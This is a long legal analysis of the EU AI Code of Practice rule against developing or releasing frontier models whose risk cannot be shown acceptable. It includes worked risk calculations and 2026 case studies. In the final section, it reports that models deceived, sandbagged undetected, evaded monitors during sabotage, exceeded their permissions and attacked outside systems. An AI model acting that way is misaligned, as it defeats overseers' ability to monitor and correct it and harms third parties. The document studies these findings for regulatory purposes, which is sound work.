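The safety measures may include removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and expanding access gradually. They must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. Security measures protect the model from theft, including by attackers whom the Code describes as comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. These protections must last until the company publishes the parameters or securely deletes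 them, so they also apply to unreleased models. The Code exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one.

The new assessment has to start from the beginning because a safeguard can shift a risk elsewhere as well as reduce it. If only vetted customers can use a model, fewer people can misuse it directly, but a customer's account becomes worth stealing. However, the company doesn't have to repeat the parts of its earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

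The hypothetical provider from the earlier example can now try again. It had cautiously estimated that its safeguards would stop 80% of cases, which left a risk of 0.2% a year, above its limit of 0.1%.

Suppose the provider now offers the model only to vetted users, and estimates that this reduces the yearly chance that the model contributes to a catastrophe, before other safeguards, from 1% to 0.3%. With the same safeguards as before, the remaining chance is 0.3% × 0.20, or 0.06% a year. This is below the limit, so the provider may release the restricted version.

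This result also leaves more room for error. With open access, the safeguards had to stop at least 90% of cases, but now they need to stop only about 67%. If the provider is confident that they stop 80%, the vetting can also work less well than expected, because a 0.5% chance without the other safeguards would be reduced to exactly 0.1%.

Multiplying the figures like this can understate the risk. Vetting mostly removes casual troublemakers, and the people who get past it with false papers or a stolen account are probably better than average at defeating filters too. If the safeguards stop only 60% of their attempts, the remaining risk is 0.3% × 0.40, or 0.12%, and the model fails. The provider therefore has to test its safeguards against the attackers who would remain after vetting, rather than reuse the 80% from the first assessment.

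### When no safeguard is good enough

The Code sets no limit on the number of rounds, no deadline, and no point at which the company must abandon the model. If nothing makes the risk acceptable, the company can never proceed under its own process. This could easily happen. In an example from the third draft, a model that could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state would have needed a level of security that did not yet exist. The draft also required companies to state, where appropriate, that they had no adequate safeguards for a tier, but the final text omits this requirement.

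Unlimited attempts also tempt the company to keep testing until the model passes. If each assessment had an independent 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, the chance of at least one wrong pass in five attempts would be about 41%. Real attempts aren't independent, and the company is supposed to improve the safeguards each time, but a later pass may still be partly due to luck. The company could also loosen its criteria between rounds by updating its Framework.

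The Code offers some protection against this. If the company releases the model, its Model Report must include all test results relevant to understanding the risks, which should cover the failures as well as the final success. The company must also record its key decisions and be able to show the AI Office its records on request.

The requirement not to proceed with development is harder to interpret, because it would be unworkable if taken literally. A company can't assess a model before any of it exists, so it could never start. And if an assessment failed to show that the risk was acceptable, the company could not train the model to refuse harmful requests, because that training is also development, even though Measure 4.2 requires the company to add safeguards.

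A more sensible reading separates the risks of developing a model from the risks of releasing it. A model too dangerous to sell might be safe enough to keep on well-protected computers while researchers work on it. Development should stop when the danger arises inside the company, for example because the next stage of training would make the model much too capable for its security measures. The Code's definition of "use" includes use by the signatory itself, so a company must still consider whether the risk is acceptable when only its own staff use the model, or when the model writes code for the next one.

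Safety research should usually be possible under this reading. The Code requires testers to draw out a model's full capabilities, and it provides for outside evaluators to examine versions with the fewest safeguards once a model is on the market. It is therefore unlikely to forbid the same work on a model that its developer has held back, provided the conditions are secure. But the text contains no express exception for research, and a company could describe work as safety research when it mainly makes the model more powerful.

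The third draft of the Code gave more guidance on this. It would have required companies to set milestones before training began, such as every two- to four-fold increase in effective computation, and to have procedures for spotting changes in risk that justified "pausing development". Its examples of dangers during development included a model that could copy itself out of the company's systems, and AI help that made researchers five times as productive. Measure 1.2 of the final Code provides for quicker tests at suitable points in development, and a fuller assessment if the results call for one, but it does not mention pausing.

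### What the AI Office learns before release

The Office can receive the company's main documents quite late. A signatory must confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. The Office gets access within five business days of that confirmation. For a company whose first such model goes on the market on Monday 1 March 2027, the latest possible dates are:

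- 15 February: the company confirms its Framework.
- 22 February: the AI Office has access to the Framework.
- 1 March: the model goes on the market, and the Model Report is due.
- 22 March: the full Model Report is due if the company has used the permitted delay.

If the company notified the Commission during training, as will often happen, the four-week rule makes the first two dates earlier. The Office may also know the Framework from an earlier model. Even then, it may not see why this model is acceptable until the day of release.

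Measure 7.7 allows a delay of up to 15 business days, but only if the Office considers that the company is acting in good faith and the company promptly supplies an interim report. That report must contain the justification for accepting the risks, the safety margins, the conditions under which the justification would fail, how the company made its decision, and any important changes in the wider risk landscape. It need not yet contain the test results, the sample outputs or the outside evaluators' reports. The public could therefore be using the model for up to three weeks before the Office receives most of the evidence for the company's conclusion.

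The third draft would have given the Office more time. Companies would have had to send an assessment of the particular model within four weeks of the notification, including forecasts of its capabilities, any results so far and planned safeguards. The full report would have been due by release, with no extra 15 days. The chairs recorded providers' complaints about paperwork and expected to simplify the process further. The final Code has no equivalent of the early assessment.

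The company decides whether Measure 4.2 allows it to proceed, and it does not need the Office's approval to release the model. The Office can use the reports to examine that decision, mostly afterwards.

### Deciding against release

A company that decides not to release a model may not have to tell anyone, because the Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market. The third draft of the Code explicitly exempted companies from notifying the Office about models they would not place on the EU market, though they had to consider doing so if they put such a model to significant internal use. The final Code contains neither provision and has no separate Measure on reporting a decision not to release a model.

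The Office may still hear about it indirectly. If the company has already notified the Commission that the model meets the threshold, officials know that the model exists and can ask what happened to it. The company must also report a serious incident at any stage of a model's life, and the initial report is due within five days if, for example, the model copies itself out of secure storage. If a model in the laboratory has already reached a new tier, the company will probably have to revise the forecast of higher tiers in the Framework it sends to the Office.

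None of this requires a provider to explain a failed assessment. An explanation would be useful to the Office, because competitors may be only months behind and about to face the same danger. But an automatic duty to report might discourage companies from recording their doubts clearly, and it would give more people access to detailed descriptions of dangerous capabilities. A short confidential notice would avoid most of these problems, but the Code does not require one.

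### How an acceptance can lapse

Measure 7.6 requires the company to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting a risk. This could happen, for example, when one of the conditions it listed under Measure 7.2 occurs.

This may happen without any change to the model. One of the Code's examples is a serious incident, or a near miss, involving a similar model, so an incident at one company may force another to reassess its own model. Better testing methods may show that earlier tests missed something. People may start to use the model in ways the company did not expect. The model itself may also change, through further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer.

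To update the report, the company must repeat the full assessment, including the decision on whether the risks are acceptable. If it can't accept them, Measure 4.2 applies again, and the company may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company caused the problem by changing the model, it must finish this work before it makes the change available. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time". Separately, a company must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model will replace the current one within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer when compared with an accepted one.

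In the example, the provider released its model to vetted users with a remaining risk of 0.06% a year. Its report should list the conditions on which that figure depends, such as effective vetting and safeguards that stop at least two-thirds of cases. If someone then publishes a trick that leaves the safeguards stopping only 50% of cases, the risk rises to 0.3% × 0.50, or 0.15%, and the provider can no longer accept it.

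It is less clear whether a released model can stay on the market while the provider reassesses its risk. Before release, the provider cannot put the model on the market if it is in doubt whether the risk is acceptable. After release, it could argue that its earlier favourable decision stands until a new assessment replaces it. Measure 3.5 gives this argument some support, because it directs monitoring after release towards whether a risk "could be determined to not be acceptable". That reverses the burden in Measure 4.2, which requires the provider to show that the risk is acceptable.

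The stronger answer comes from the clause on foreseeable problems. Whether the safeguards now stop 50% or 55% of cases, the figure is well short of 67%, so a provider that has seen the trick work can already foresee that the next assessment will fail. It must therefore act before it has finished measuring.

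## Who is legally bound by this duty, and for which models?

The AI Act binds every provider that places a model with systemic risk on the EU market. Article 55(1)(b) requires these providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but the express rule against proceeding when they cannot show those risks to be acceptable is in the Code, which only its signatories have accepted. A company that has not signed, such as Meta, therefore has no express duty to hold back such a model. Whether the Act implies that duty depends on how broadly a court would read "mitigate".

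### Does a duty to mitigate include a duty not to release?

Elsewhere in the Act, the legislators included explicit bans and a test of acceptability, but Article 55 contains neither. Article 5 bans some practices, such as building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet, and a company cannot escape the ban by adding safeguards. Article 9(5) requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. This requirement is very close to the Code's test, but the Omnibus has postponed it, along with the other rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the earliest.

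The argument for an implied duty relies on the purpose of Article 55. Lawyers interpret EU legislation by its wording, context and purpose, and prefer a reading that gives a provision practical effect (the principle of *effet utile*). The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies these methods to another part of the Code. Under this approach, a duty to mitigate would achieve little if a provider could record that its safeguards had failed and release the model anyway. Withholding a model is also a way to mitigate its risk, and sometimes the only effective one.

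The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this argument some support. Measures under Article 55(1) should be "effective, adequate, and proportionate to the systemic risks", and if no safeguard is effective, only withholding the model meets that standard. The Act also lets the Commission have a model recalled, which would be odd if a provider could never be at fault for leaving it on the market.

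The argument against an implied duty relies on the wording. To mitigate a risk is to reduce it, and a provider can reduce a risk a great deal without making it acceptable. Legislators put "acceptable" in Article 9(5) but not in Article 55. The recall power can also count against an implied duty, because it leaves the decision to the Commission. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and courts are reluctant to punish a company that heavily for breaking a rule the text does not state.

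The argument from wording seems stronger against a duty as broad as the Code's. Under Measure 4.2, doubt is enough to stop a release, but Article 55 does not put the burden of proof on the provider in this way. A company that used the best available tests and safeguards and remained unsure can reasonably claim that it assessed and mitigated the risk.

If a provider releases a model after its own tests show that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon and that users get round every filter within an hour, it has not meaningfully mitigated the risk. The Act therefore probably forbids release when mitigation has plainly failed, but not when the provider cannot show that mitigation has succeeded. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative answer.

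According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Following the Code is therefore enough, but this endorsement does not settle the question either, because it does not show that the Act requires every measure in the Code.

### What a signature changes

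Signing the Code is voluntary and does not make it legally binding. If a signatory released a model in breach of Measure 4.2, the Commission would have to establish a breach of the Act to fine the company. The Code would still matter as evidence, because the company's Framework and Model Report would show what it had promised and what it knew.

Under Article 55(2), adhering to the Code helps a provider demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's guidelines say it will focus enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when setting fines. A provider that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit for the duties that chapter covers. Only a harmonised European standard, and not even full adherence to the Code, would create a presumption of conformity, which is a legal assumption that the provider complies unless someone shows otherwise.

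Providers that do not adhere to the Code must show by other adequate means that they comply, and report their measures to the AI Office. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which the provider compares its measures with the Code's and explains how its own measures satisfy the Act. These providers may also receive more requests for information and model access, because the Office knows less about how they work.

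Measure 4.2 therefore has some effect on non-signatories too. If a company's gap analysis shows that it has no rule against releasing a model of doubtful safety, it will have to explain what it does instead. If it does nothing, it will struggle to show that it mitigates risk. If it weighs the remaining risk against the model's benefits, it departs from the Code but may still comply with Article 55.

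The guidelines do not bind providers. They set out how the Commission interprets the Act and will enforce it, and each case still needs its own assessment. Signatories have gone further by agreeing to interpret the Code in line with the AI Office's guidance, and the Office discusses its interpretation with them in a Signatory Taskforce. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the Office's report on the July 2026 meeting allows marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with strict requirements for evidence and procedure. Such clauses typically let a company accept a risk because other companies' models already create it. Signatories would find this limit hard to ignore because of their agreement to follow the Office's guidance, which non-signatories have not made.

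The duty falls on the company, not on individual managers. But Commitment 8 of the Code requires a signatory to assign four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. According to the European Commission's study, the people who hold these responsibilities must also get suitable staff, money, information and computing power. Assigning the responsibilities should make it easier to find out who approved a release, but it does not make that person liable under the Act.

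### Who has signed

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. The other 15 are IBM, ServiceNow, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, WRITER, Bria AI, LINAGORA, Pleias, Almawave, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI, the developer of Grok, has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has accepted Measure 4.2 but must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

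Far fewer than 22 companies are likely to need the rule against proceeding. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the drafters of the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have models with systemic risk. The European Commission lets companies without such models sign the chapter voluntarily, and some of the smaller signatories probably belong in that group.

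Meta is not on the list. It refused to sign in 2025, claiming that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Euronews (2025) noted that Meta would still have to comply with the Act. *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026) reported that Meta had accepted a European code of practice, but that was a separate code on telling people when AI has made the content they see.

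None of the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, appears on the list. TechInformed observed that the first list had no companies from China either. Chinese developers that supply models with systemic risk in the EU have the same duties under Article 55 as any other provider, and must appoint a representative in the EU before they supply those models.

In late August 2026 the Commission sent requests for information about safety and security to more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Code has fewer signatories than that, so some of the recipients must be non-signatories. A request does not imply wrongdoing.

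Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that companies that refuse to sign lose the legal certainty that signatories enjoy. But refusing helps a company that expects to release a model of doubtful safety, because it can argue about the meaning of "mitigate" without having promised to proceed only if the risk is acceptable.

### A model that the company only uses itself

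The AI Act does not make clear whether it applies to models that companies use internally, whereas California's law on frontier AI expressly covers the risks of internal use. Companies often use their best models internally before anyone else can. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary (Pistillo, 2025, updated to May 2026), reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and that METR found companies' internal models to be about two months ahead of public ones on average. A particular worry is that companies will use their internal models to build still more powerful ones, with less and less human involvement.

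It is fairly clear that the duty covers a model being developed for the market, because Article 55(1)(b) includes risks that stem from development. The European Commission counts a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run, the stage that gives it its general abilities, and treats any later training by the provider as part of the same model's life. If a company sells one version and keeps a more capable version from the same run for its own engineers, the duty to assess and mitigate risks covers both.

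The dispute is over whether the Act applies to a model that the company never sells in any version. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models the article mentions only placing on the market. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use in the Union. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues interpret "putting into service" as referring to internal deployment and apply it to models as well as systems. The article's wording does not support applying it to models.

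Pistillo argues that the Act also covers internal models. To do useful work inside a company, a model needs tools, data and permissions, so the company builds it into an AI system. When the company supplies that system to its staff in the EU, it puts the system into service. Recital 97 of the Act then treats the model as placed on the market, because the provider has integrated it into its own AI system and put that system into service.

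Recital 97 also has an exception for models used only in internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. In its March 2025 questions and answers, the European Commission interpreted this exception as not covering models with systemic risk, so such a model could fall under the Act even if only the company's researchers used it.

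The guidelines that followed in July are less clear. They count a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. But they do not repeat that a model with systemic risk can never qualify for the exception. Using a model to write much of the code for the company's next commercial model could well count as essential, while using it only to help with the company's accounts probably would not.

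Pistillo's argument has two weaknesses. First, it relies on recital 97, and a recital can help a court interpret a law but cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain. Second, if only engineers in San Francisco use the system, the company has not supplied it for use in the Union. Pistillo points out that the Act also applies to foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, for example when European staff work with research the system produced. But that rule also covers systems, so it applies to the model only with the help of recital 97.

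Pistillo also considers a shorter argument, that "placing on the market" includes use in the provider's own business. He finds it less persuasive because this reading would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

The Code is broader than the Act on this point. Measure 4.2 applies to development and use, and a signatory's Framework must take account of the models it is developing or using, as well as those it sells. A signatory could argue that the Code is only a means of complying with Article 55, so it cannot cover a model that the Act does not. This argument has some merit, because the Commission can enforce only the Act.

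If a company finds a model too dangerous to release, the Code requires the company to withhold it, but withholding it may take the model outside the Act, even if the company's own staff keep using it every day.

### Models for research

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out research models that have not reached the market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on a system or model before it reaches the market or goes into service. Article 2(6) separately exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

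A university that trains a model to study how deception arises, and never offers it to anyone, is therefore outside the Act. The rules for companies are less simple, because Article 2(8) seems to conflict with Article 55(1)(b), which covers risks from development. The European Commission resolves the conflict by applying some duties before release to models intended for the market, so a company cannot ignore the risks until launch by calling its preparations research.

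Pistillo interprets Article 2(8) as protecting only the work that comes before internal deployment. Once staff are using the model, the company would need to rely on Article 2(6), which applies only if it developed the model specifically for scientific research and has no other purpose for it. A general-purpose model is by definition suited to many tasks, and a company that uses one to design its next product also has a commercial purpose. But much of the work inside an AI company is recognisably scientific, and Pistillo describes this exception as complex. A company would have a much stronger case for exempting a model it built solely to test safety methods than for exempting its everyday coding assistant.

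The Code has no research exemption of its own. A signatory can argue that a research model outside the Act is also outside the Code, for the same reason as other internal models. If the Act covers a research model, Measure 4.2 applies to that model even if only scientists use it.

### A model offered everywhere but the EU

Chapter V controls only what companies may supply in the EU, so a developer that keeps a model out of the EU has no duties under the chapter for that model. This leaves a gap in protection, because an attacker could use a model available only in Asia to plan an attack on a European city.

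Indirect supply is a harder case. Suppose an American developer licenses its model to a Canadian company, which builds it into a chatbot and sells the chatbot in Spain. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the model reaches the EU market along with the chatbot, and the American developer is its provider. The developer can avoid this by excluding "in a clear and unequivocal way" the model's distribution and use in the EU, including its use in products intended for the EU.

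If it does, the Canadian company becomes the provider of the model. It would then have to assess and mitigate the systemic risks of a model it did not train and may be able to access only over the internet. It probably could not do this properly, so it would be safest to keep the chatbot out of the EU. The guidelines do not explain what makes an exclusion clear and unequivocal. A ban in the licence is the obvious method, but it is less convincing if the developer knows customers ignore it and does nothing.

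In the Code, "making available on the market" refers to the EU market, but "development" and "use" have no geographical limit. Read literally, Measure 4.2 could stop a signatory from developing a model that it intends to sell only in the United States. That reading is probably too broad, because the Code exists to implement Article 55, which concerns systemic risks at EU level from models the Act covers. A signatory may still apply the same rule everywhere, since a different release process for each region would be inconvenient.

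### Release to selected partners

A company that gives a dangerous model only to a few vetted partners, such as security firms, can still be placing it on the EU market. The Act sets no minimum number of customers, and one of the European Commission's examples of placing a model on the market is copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure. Supplying the model this way to a single bank in Frankfurt would therefore count, even if the bank paid nothing.

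The provider's duties under Article 55 apply in full to such a release. If the provider has signed the Code, it must complete the full assessment and find the risks acceptable before the first delivery. Limiting the release to a small group of trusted users may make the risks easier to find acceptable, because it removes many of the ways the model could do harm.

Giving a model to outside testers is different, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market. This covers an evaluator that looks for dangerous abilities on the provider's behalf. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and a bank that uses the model for its real work is receiving a supply even if the contract calls the arrangement a pilot. In many early-access programmes, partners both use the model and report faults. The guidelines contain no example of this, so the Commission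 would have to look at what each partner does.

When all the partners are outside the EU, the Act applies only if one of them brings the model into the EU, for example inside a product, and the developer has not clearly excluded this.

### Models that anyone can download

The Act has no general exemption for models whose parameters anyone can download. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers of free and open-source models do not have to meet some documentation duties or appoint a representative in the EU, unless the model has systemic risk. Even providers of models without systemic risk must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content. The exemption exists because openness already provides much of the transparency that the documentation is meant to provide. That reason does not apply to risks such as a model helping someone attack a power grid.

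A developer that uploads an open model to another company's website remains its provider. Because it cannot take back downloaded copies, most of its mitigation has to work before release. The European Commission accepts that safety measures may be harder to apply after an open release, so providers may need to assess and mitigate the risks beforehand. This strengthens the case for an implied duty not to release, since the provider of an open model cannot rely as much as the provider of a hosted one on a promise to keep mitigating the risk after launch.

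Open release also lets others modify a model. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version, and so responsible for it, if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission counts a modification as significant if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is 10²⁵. If the person modifying a model with systemic risk cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

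Someone who modifies a model with systemic risk and crosses the computation threshold takes on all the duties of Article 55 for the modified version. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of that computation, so the person who does it will rarely reach the threshold. But the threshold is only indicative, and the change in risk could still be large enough to make them a provider.

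The Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of many smaller ones. A developer that releases a model openly should therefore assess it assuming that someone will remove its refusals.

The Code's rule also applies to signatories' open models. Mistral AI, which publishes many of its models, has signed. Meta and DeepSeek, which have also published powerful models, have not, so the express rule against proceeding does not bind some of the developers whose mistakes would be hardest to undo.

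### Models from before August 2025

Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Whether a model qualifies for this extra time depends on when the provider first supplied it in the EU, so even a release to a few European partners in July 2025 should be enough.

It is less clear how far the extra time extends to updates. In its guidelines, the European Commission applies the transitional rule to older models "throughout their entire lifecycle" and counts later training by the provider as part of the same lifecycle. A provider could therefore keep improving a model from before August 2025 and claim the 2027 deadline for every new version. But the phrase may plausibly mean only that the duties will cover every stage of the model's life once the deadline has passed. The rule's purpose also supports a narrower reading, since it gives providers time to bring old products into line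 and was hardly meant for much more dangerous new versions. On either reading, a model from a new pre-training run has to comply at once.

In some cases, the guidelines do not require providers of older models to retrain them or make them unlearn material, for example where information about the training data is missing or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve. The provider must disclose and justify such cases in its copyright policy and training summary, which suggests that the Commission had copyright in mind. This exception would be a weak justification for leaving a dangerous ability in a model.

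The Code has no general exception for older models, so signatories have promised to follow Measure 4.2 for them too. But the Commission uses the Code to judge compliance with the Act, and providers do not have to comply for older models until August 2027. Before then, the Commission would have little basis for acting against a signatory that kept an older model on the market despite doubts about its risk.

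Models still in training on 2 August 2025 get no such extension. The Commission expected their providers to notify it within two weeks if the models had systemic risk, and promised particular consideration to companies that had never released such a model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers that do not comply. A company can therefore sell two models with similar abilities in the EU, one already subject to enforcement under Article 55 and the other exempt for almost another year.

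## What have developers done when their own tests showed dangerous capabilities?

In 2026, Anthropic withheld one model from the general public, and OpenAI delayed one model and shelved another, after their own tests revealed dangerous abilities or behaviour. Measure 4.2 of the Code could have required similar decisions, but neither company gave the Code as a reason when it announced them. Both companies also have general policies that, unlike the Code, let their safeguards depend on what competitors do.

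### Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In the company's tests, the model found previously unknown security flaws (zero-days) in major operating systems and web browsers, and exploited them without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports on the testing, says the same skills could help defenders and attackers. The company therefore gave the model only to a few partners that maintain important software, on terms that limited them to cybersecurity work.

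Anthropic held back a model that its general safety policy would have let it release. The company states that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, it assessed chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. For new kinds of weapon, it expected the risk to stay low, "with substantial uncertainty", even if it released the model to everyone. It assessed cyber offence separately.

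Anthropic acknowledged weaknesses in this assessment. The model was too capable for many of the most objective tests to be useful, so the company relied more on trends and staff impressions. Late in the process, it also found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities. Under the Code, such doubts should widen the safety margin.

Anthropic cited neither the Code nor the Act when it explained the release decision. It is also doubtful that the model was on the EU market in April. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) described the partners as a select group of US companies and treated the model as not yet deployed in the EU. Anthropic names an Irish subsidiary as the provider of its general-purpose models in the European Economic Area, but that does not show that anyone there had access to this one. If a partner's engineers in,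 say, Dublin used it, Anthropic might have supplied it for use in the Union without launching it there.

The date of release is disputed too. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, presents evidence that launch partners had the model well before 7 April, and questions which deployments Anthropic counts as public under its own policy. If any partner with early access was European, the provider's duties under the Act would have started when that partner got the model.

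The restriction applied only to people outside the company. Anthropic's staff had used an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. In a separate risk report, Anthropic described heavy internal use for coding and generating data. Measure 4.2 covers a signatory's own use of a model, so keeping a model from the public meets only part of the Code's requirements.

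### OpenAI delays GPT-6 Astra, then releases it

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber in the company's Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

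On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity level in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

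In tests led by experts, Astra built an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control of the system. When tested on 20 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, it found and used two others that nobody had reported.

OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks and held back larger training runs for later versions until 28 August. It attributed this partly to a July incident in which its agents had attacked the company Hugging Face. Its new safeguards included monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

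OpenAI released Astra broadly on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. At first, it let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and it planned to give defenders wider access later. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, the general version refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. In another test, the previous model tried 56% of the time to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task, while Astra never did.

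However, monitoring had become a weaker safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra reveals less incriminating information in its written reasoning than the earlier model did. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI stresses that these were mostly artificial tests and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Even so, the results were evidence that the monitoring OpenAI relies on could miss some misbehaviour.

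This makes Astra the closest of the three cases to the problem in Measure 4.2, where a signatory may doubt the safeguards as well as the model. OpenAI decided in favour of release, concluding that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release under our Preparedness Framework". Its two September posts gave no estimate of the risk that remained with all the safeguards working together, so an outsider cannot tell how large a margin for error it left. If OpenAI supplied the model in the EU, the AI Office should have received a fuller justification in the Model Report.

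OpenAI did not mention the EU, the Code or the Act in either post. It called Astra the most capable model it had "ever broadly deployed" and did not say it was excluding Europe, so this release probably brought Astra under Article 55.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond the task it had permission to do. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes used outside tools when that was unsafe. The model was also less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the danger of unauthorised actions.

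The problem was mainly the model's behaviour, not a new level of ability. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. Jain did not link this bar to a published risk tier. The findings are relevant to loss of control, one of the Code's four risks, but a model can be too unreliable to sell without being dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI judged the systemic risk unacceptable or only the product.

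OpenAI never put this model on the EU market. Press accounts of the decision describe the company's own standards, not European rules. So does OpenAI's later explanation, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which describes holding back models like this one "when we need more time to meet our safety standards". That sounds more like a delay than a permanent refusal, and resembles the Code's cycle of withholding a model, improving its safeguards and assessing it again.

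The decision probably cost OpenAI less than it would have cost a company with nothing else to sell. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* noted that OpenAI had added two other GPT-6 models the week before and planned to release more soon.

In the November post, OpenAI also describes new procedures, which it attributes to the Hugging Face incident. It now uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular purpose. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to outside users. Measure 4.2 covers the same three activities: development, use and supply.

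Later in November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen unnamed sources, that both companies had much more powerful models they were struggling to make safe for release. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only or stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson said in response that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

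If the companies use their best models only internally, fewer cases will test the rule on release. Measure 4.2 would still apply to signatories' own use of those models, but the Commission's power to enforce it would depend on whether the Act covers such models, which is unsettled.

### When competitors have weaker safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a clause for the case where another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. "We may adjust our requirements" if that happens, OpenAI wrote when it announced the 2025 version. It would first confirm that the risks in the wider world had really changed, and it would have to find that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

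Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company describes the policy as a voluntary framework meant to ensure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs".

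A serious argument for such clauses is that one company's restraint does little without a rule that applies to every company. If a careful company stops alone, its customers may move to a less careful one, and the public may face the same danger with weaker protection. The careful company also loses money and influence it could have used to improve safety. In the Mythos card, Anthropic called it "alarming" that the world was moving quickly towards superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry.

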